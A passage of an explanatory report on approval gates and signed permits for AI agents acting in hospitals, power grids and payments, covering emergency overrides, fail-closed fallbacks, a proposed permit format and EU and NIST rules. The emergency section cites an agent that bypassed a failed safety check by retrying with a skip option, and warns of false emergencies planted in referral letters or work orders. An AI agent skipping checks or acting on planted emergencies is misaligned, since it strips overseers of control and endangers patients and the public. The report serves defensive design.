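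p × harm of a wrong action > (1 − p) × harm of delaying a right one

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, waiting is justified only if a wrong action is more than 19 times as harmful as a delay.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Many hospitals use "break the glass" access. A clinician who tries to open a record outside her usual access sees a warning, gives a reason and gets in immediately. The records system logs the access, and privacy staff can review it afterwards instead of approving it in advance. The emergency procedure also has to work when the system that controls access is down, for example through a read-only copy of the records.

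HIPAA's procedure covers access to information, but drug cabinets on hospital wards have a similar override for treatment. It lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used the override to get a sedative for a patient before a scan. She took out a paralyzing drug by mistake, and the patient died. An emergency exception removes a check whenever someone uses it, even when there is no emergency.

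NERC's security standards for the grid recognize "CIP exceptional circumstances", which are events such as a risk of injury or death, a natural disaster, civil unrest, an imminent equipment or software failure, or a cyberattack that requires emergency help, when they affect safety or grid reliability. A utility must have a policy for declaring them. A declaration suspends only the requirements that mention the exception. Under CIP-004, for instance, a utility can give an outside technician access before she has completed her training. A broken gate might qualify as a software failure, but the exception doesn't authorize anyone to close a breaker while a crew is working on the line.

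A delayed payment is usually tolerable because the payer can cover the late fee or lost interest afterwards. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. A delay is more serious if it makes a company miss payroll or leaves a traveler unable to pay for a hotel at midnight, though even then a person can often pay another way.

### Failing closed or falling back

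A gate that can't reach a reviewer or get the data it needs can refuse the action and wait, or it can trigger a safe action that qualified people chose in advance. AWS recommends having a fallback for when nobody answers in time, typically blocking the action. Blocking works when the current state is safe.

| Situation | If the gate refuses and waits | Possible preset action |
|---|---|---|
| Routine increase in hydrocortisone | The patient stays on the current dose | Keep the current order and notify the physician |
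| Sudden, severe lack of cortisol | The patient may die | A nurse gives an injection under a standing protocol |
| Planned line maintenance | The work starts late | Leave the breaker as it is |
| Overloaded line during a disturbance | Protective equipment may trip the line and overload others | Conventional software adjusts named power plants within fixed limits |
| Payment to a supplier | The supplier gets the money late | Hold the payment and notify the company |

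The grid already uses preset actions. When frequency falls too far, relays disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout. The relays follow settings that engineers chose in advance and don't wait for a control room's approval.

A preset action can't depend on missing information. It must also be tolerable when there is no emergency, because an attacker who can take the gate offline can trigger the action at will. Disconnecting customers on a false alarm would be a serious failure, so relays measure the grid frequency themselves.

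### Should an agent be able to declare an emergency?

An agent may be the first to notice an emergency. It could spot a dangerous laboratory result at night while the only physician on duty is in surgery, or respond to a grid disturbance before an operator has read the first alarm. If the agent is right, someone could die while it waits for approval. HIPAA allows hospitals to give access rights to software, so it doesn't rule out emergency access for an agent.

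However, an attacker could plant a false emergency in a referral letter or a work order. An agent may also use an exception to get around an obstacle. In one example of unwanted behavior that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check. Break-the-glass access works partly because clinicians know they may have to justify themselves to their employer. An agent has no job to lose, and it could open thousands of records before anyone reviews the first.

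The case against letting an agent's own claim of an emergency unlock an exception is stronger than the case for it. The agent can still raise the alarm, and the gate can grant the exception once it has evidence from a source the agent can't write to, such as a frequency measurement or a clinician's confirmation. A narrow exception for reading records might be worth the risk. If nobody answers a request for approval, an agent helping to treat an emergency patient could see only that patient's allergies and current drugs, and the hospital would notify staff immediately.

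For orders and commands, a preset action is safer than letting the agent decide. Some emergencies will be too unusual for any preset action, but nobody will have tested the agent on those either.

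## What would a permit have to contain in each sector?

Preset actions cover emergencies in which nobody can answer in time. For other consequential actions, the gate needs a permit that the target system can verify. No official standard defines such a permit for all three sectors, but a 2026 proposal is a starting point.

### A proposed record format

*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) describes a signed record of a gate's decision. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture for signed statements about products and software, and Munoz adapts it to agents' actions. The proposal is one author's Internet-Draft, not a standard, and expires on January 19, 2027. Munoz's company, Keel API, develops the software that implements it.

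A permit in this format contains at least:

- an identifier for the permit and for the project it belongs to
- the decision, which is "allow", "deny" or "challenge" (roughly the same as escalation)
- the subject, usually the agent
- the resource and the action
- the policy and its version
- two digests of the request, one to recognize repeats and one to fix its exact content
- the time of creation

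This minimum doesn't include an expiry time, an approver, the evidence behind the decision or a fallback. An issuer can add these fields, but they are only descriptive unless the format or an extension makes them binding. One of Munoz's examples links to a separate record of a bank officer's authority. A program checking the permit confirms that the link is well formed and the linked record is unaltered, but not that the officer had the authority.

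*From Intent to Execution Grant* fills some of these gaps with a decision record that also includes a validity period, the issuer, and digests of the evidence and of the circumstances that the gate considered. A sector's permit could combine the two designs.

### How the permit fixes the request

In Munoz's design, the software prepares the request before it computes the digest that fixes the content:

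1. It removes details that change with every attempt, such as trace numbers and timestamps.
2. It removes passwords and API keys, so that nobody can use the stored digest to guess them.
3. It sorts the remaining fields and removes unnecessary spaces.
4. It computes a SHA-256 digest of the result and puts it in the permit.

Just before sending the request, Keel's software compares it with the permit and refuses to send it if the two differ.

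The first step keeps the digest the same when the software retries a request, but two separate payments with identical contents also get the same digest. The target system therefore still has to mark each permit as used. Each sector would also have to make sure the first step doesn't remove a time that matters, such as the date a patient should start a drug.

After the request goes out, the issuer signs a closure record that contains digests of the request and the response. Keel's software copies the request digest from the permit instead of computing it again. An auditor who compares the permit with the closure record can therefore detect that someone has replaced one of them, but has to trust the earlier check to know that the right request went out. Keel's software also leaves some permits without a closure record and doesn't flag them. An auditor can't detect an action that bypassed the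 gate from either record.

Digests can leak health information too. Someone who obtains the digest of a renewal and knows the patient and the other fixed fields could work out the prescription by guessing. With about 190 drugs on Utah's list, three durations and perhaps ten doses per drug, there are only about 5,700 possibilities, which a laptop could try almost instantly. Munoz recommends adding a secret key or random value to the digest where this matters.

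### Illustration 1: a medication renewal

The three permits below are illustrations set in the United States, with invented people, equipment and numbers. The last column names the rule behind each field. "Borrowed" marks a rule that doesn't apply to the action but is a useful model for it.

In the first, a hospital's agent proposes to renew apixaban, which is not a controlled substance.

| Field | Entry | Rule behind it |
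|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | The prescribing physician, by name and license number | Federal and state prescribing law |
| Agent | Agent 12, its model version, and the physician it works for | HIPAA user identification; NIST advice on separate identities |
| Exact action | Create one order: apixaban 5 mg by mouth, twice a day, 60 tablets, no refills | DEA list of prescription details (borrowed) |
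| Target | Patient 4471's medication list | SMART single-patient access |
| Evidence and source | Last prescription, from Surescripts; kidney function within the past year and no order to stop the drug, from the EHR | Utah's proposed conditions for apixaban (borrowed) |
| Limits | Same drug and dose as before, for at most 90 days | Utah's agreement with Doctronic (borrowed) |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after approval, or any change to the patient's drugs, allergies or kidney results | Design choice |
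| Approver | The same physician, using two factors and a separate device | Prescribing law; DEA signing rule (borrowed) |
| Fallback | Keep the draft and alert the physician; if the tablets are running out, ask a pharmacist about an emergency refill | State rules on emergency refills |
| Log entry | Evidence shown, approval, order as stored, pharmacy's confirmation | HIPAA audit controls |

A change to the record invalidates the permit only if it affects certain parts. Nurses and laboratory systems add to a hospital patient's record all day, so a permit tied to the whole record would rarely stay valid long enough to use.

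The gate can confirm that a recent kidney result exists, but the physician still has to weigh the patient's risk of bleeding against the risk of a stroke. The fallback matters because a patient who suddenly stops taking apixaban is more likely to have a clot.

### Illustration 2: a release of solar output

In the second illustration, a utility has capped the output of three solar plants on a distribution feeder, a line that supplies local customers. The plants ask to raise their combined output from 2.0 to 2.4 megawatts.

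| Field | Entry | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | The operator on duty at the distribution control center | The utility's own procedures; NERC certification generally doesn't reach this level |
| Agent | Agent 3, with its own identity and model version | IEC 62443 identity rules; CISA advice |
| Exact action | Raise the cap from 2.0 to 2.2 megawatts | Xia's trial step (research design) |
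| Target | Three named solar plants on feeder 7 | Select-before-operate (borrowed) |
| Evidence and source | Simulation from the state estimate; new readings from four customers' meters; work tags from SCADA | Xia's independent check; worker-safety rules on tags |
| Limits | Meter reading plus predicted rise of no more than 1.05 at each meter; no tag that forbids the change | Voltage range for customers; worker-safety rules |
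| Expiry | Five minutes after the oldest meter reading | Design choice |
| Approver | The operator on duty | CISA advice to keep a person in the loop |
| Fallback | Keep the cap at 2.0; return to 2.0 if the voltage passes the limit after the change | IEC 62443 predetermined state |
| Log entry | Readings, prediction, approval, new cap, voltage measured afterwards | CISA advice on logging |

Suppose the highest meter reading is 1.034 and the simulation predicts that the full increase would add 0.012, bringing it to 1.046, just within the limit. The permit therefore covers only half of the increase, which should add about 0.006. A quarter would add about 0.003, which could be too small to distinguish from meter error. If the voltage rises as predicted, the gate can issue a second permit for the step from 2.2 to 2.4 megawatts.

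The safe fallback for this permit is to keep the plants at the old cap, which means losing some solar power. A permit to relieve an overloaded line would need a different fallback.

### Illustration 3: a supplier payment

The third permit is for the company in the earlier example, whose gate blocked a change to supplier 4471's bank details. The supplier's real account number still ends in 2210.

| Field | Entry | Rule behind it |
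|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | The accounts clerk who asked for the payment | The company's own delegation of authority |
| Agent | Agent 8, working for the clerk, with the right to prepare payments but not release them | Dual control |
| Exact action | Pay $7,480.00 for invoice 3392, once | EU dynamic linking (borrowed) |
| Target | Supplier 4471's account ending in 2210 | EU dynamic linking (borrowed) |
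| Evidence and source | Order and delivery record, from the purchasing system; bank and phone details unchanged for 30 days, from the supplier database | Design choice |
| Limits | Listed suppliers only; below $10,000 per payment; $25,000 a day across all agents | Written instructions to the bank under Article 4A; the daily total is a design choice |
| Expiry | End of the business day, or any change to the supplier's record | Design choice |
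| Approver | The finance manager, with a login the agent can't use | Dual control |
| Fallback | Hold the payment and notify the clerk and the manager | Design choice |
| Log entry | Approval, payment number, bank's confirmation | Evidence for a dispute under Article 4A |

The 30-day condition catches the two-step fraud that starts with a change of phone number. It will also delay payments to some honest suppliers who have just changed banks, so the company needs a way for a person to make an exception.

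If the bank doesn't reply, the gate shouldn't issue another permit for invoice 3392 until the outcome is known.

### The three permits compared

| | Medication renewal | Solar release | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding question | Should this patient still take this drug? | Will the voltage stay within its limits? | Did the company agree to this amount and payee? |
| What can answer it | A physician's judgment | A simulation and independent measurements | Consent from someone with authority, checked against company records |
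| What ends the permit early | A new drug, allergy or kidney result | Old readings or a new tag | A change to the supplier's record |
| Result of a wrong refusal | Missed doses | Lost solar power | A late payment |
| What binding rules mainly require | A licensed prescriber, user identification and a log | Safe voltage and respect for work tags | Little; Article 4A mostly determines who bears the loss |

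Only a minority of the fields come from binding rules. Most of the others come from voluntary guidance, research designs or rules written for a different kind of action. An organization that adopted such permits would go well beyond its legal duties, and its auditors might have no official standard to check the permits against.

The three permits can still share much of their software. A hospital that orders drugs and also pays suppliers could run one service that identifies the agent and the person behind it, ties the permit to the exact request, enforces the expiry time and keeps the signed log. The log could follow the same rules in all three sectors. For example, *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), Munoz's companion draft, includes revocations and their causes in what an audit record should cover.

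Each sector would first have to agree on units and number formats, because 15 mg and 0.015 g are the same dose but produce different digests. For delegation, Munoz requires that a program be able to check, using published comparison rules, that a permit derived from another is no broader than the original. Those rules would have to differ between payments and drug doses.

The sectors can't share a service that checks the content of an action, because it would have to consult a physician about the apixaban, a network model and meters about the solar plants, and the company's records and finance manager about the invoice.

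### Which actions need which approval

Many actions don't need a person's approval. The table suggests four levels.

| Approval | Health records | Grid | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing policy | Read the drug list of a patient in an open task; draft an order | Read exported measurements; run a simulation | Match invoices to orders; draft a payment |
| Fresh automatic check | Send a record to a specialist on a list of routine recipients | Release solar output when the predicted voltage is far from the limit | Pay a fixed monthly fee to a listed supplier |
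| A person | Renew apixaban; change a dose | Release solar output near the limit; open a breaker for planned work | Pay an invoice that varies; change bank details |
| Closed to agents | Sign a controlled-substance prescription | Close a breaker on a tagged line | Release a payment the agent prepared |

A standing policy is enough when the action stays within an assigned task and changes nothing outside a draft. The policy still needs limits, even for actions that only read data. A new automatic check for each action is suitable when an ordinary program can evaluate the action using current, trustworthy facts. A person has to make the decision when the action requires judgment or consent, or when the law requires a human to decide.

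The last row contains actions that the law reserves for people, or that would defeat another safeguard. In every sector, it should also include changes to the agent's own rights, the gate's policy and the log. An organization can leave all of these off the closed list of actions that the agent may propose.

The level depends on the circumstances as well as the operation. The same solar release may need only an automatic check at noon on a day of high demand, but an operator's approval on a Sunday when demand is low and the voltage is already high. CISA's advice would favor having a person approve the release in both cases, so a utility that automates the first should have good evidence that its meters and phase records are accurate.

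### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, require some of what a permit would contain for "high-risk" systems, although the Act doesn't require a permit for each action. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Companies that use the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

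A permit log would supply much of the record that Article 12 calls for, but it would miss some failures, such as an order the agent should have proposed but didn't. Having a person approve permits helps meet Article 14 if that person has the time and information to refuse. Overseers also need a way to stop the agent altogether, which approving individual permits doesn't provide.

These duties depend on the purpose of the system:

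| Sector | Main high-risk uses | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply | December 2, 2027 |
| Health | AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside conformity assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Health | Emergency patient triage; eligibility for public health services | December 2, 2027 |
| Finance | Assessing people's creditworthiness; risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | December 2, 2027 |

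The duties for uses listed in the AI Act itself were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises that the delay gives businesses more time but doesn't materially reduce the work.

If the three illustrations were set in the EU, the renewal agent would probably be high-risk as a medical device, but the supplier payment would not be high-risk, because ordinary payments aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

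The solar agent is harder to classify. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union explains that a system intended only for automation or better performance has no safety function. A vendor could describe the release of solar power as serving only those purposes, but a failure that pushed the voltage too high might damage customers' equipment. The vendor could reply that the gate would catch the error. The gate is clearly meant for safety, but if it only applies rules that people wrote, it is probably not an AI system under the Act.

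A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor could therefore release a renewal agent in early 2028 and avoid the duties for years. The duties would apply sooner if the vendor replaced the underlying model and that counted as a significant change, but the postponing regulation doesn't specifically address whether it does.

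The duties for medical devices may also change before they apply. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify where existing product laws provide equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there.

### NIST's planned control overlays

In the United States, NIST publishes SP 800-53, a general catalog of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalog to one kind of system by selecting and modifying controls and adding guidance. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

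NIST's overlays for AI agents are still being planned. NIST has released a concept paper for the whole project and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but its project page lists no draft for agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent system as one that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision, but it doesn't specify which decisions need a person.

SP 800-53 already includes controls for least privilege, approval by two people and the content of audit records. An agent overlay could turn these into standard requirements for the agent, approver and log fields of a permit. According to NIST, organizations outside the federal government could adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they liked. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a hospital would still need its own rules for deciding whether an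 apixaban renewal is safe.
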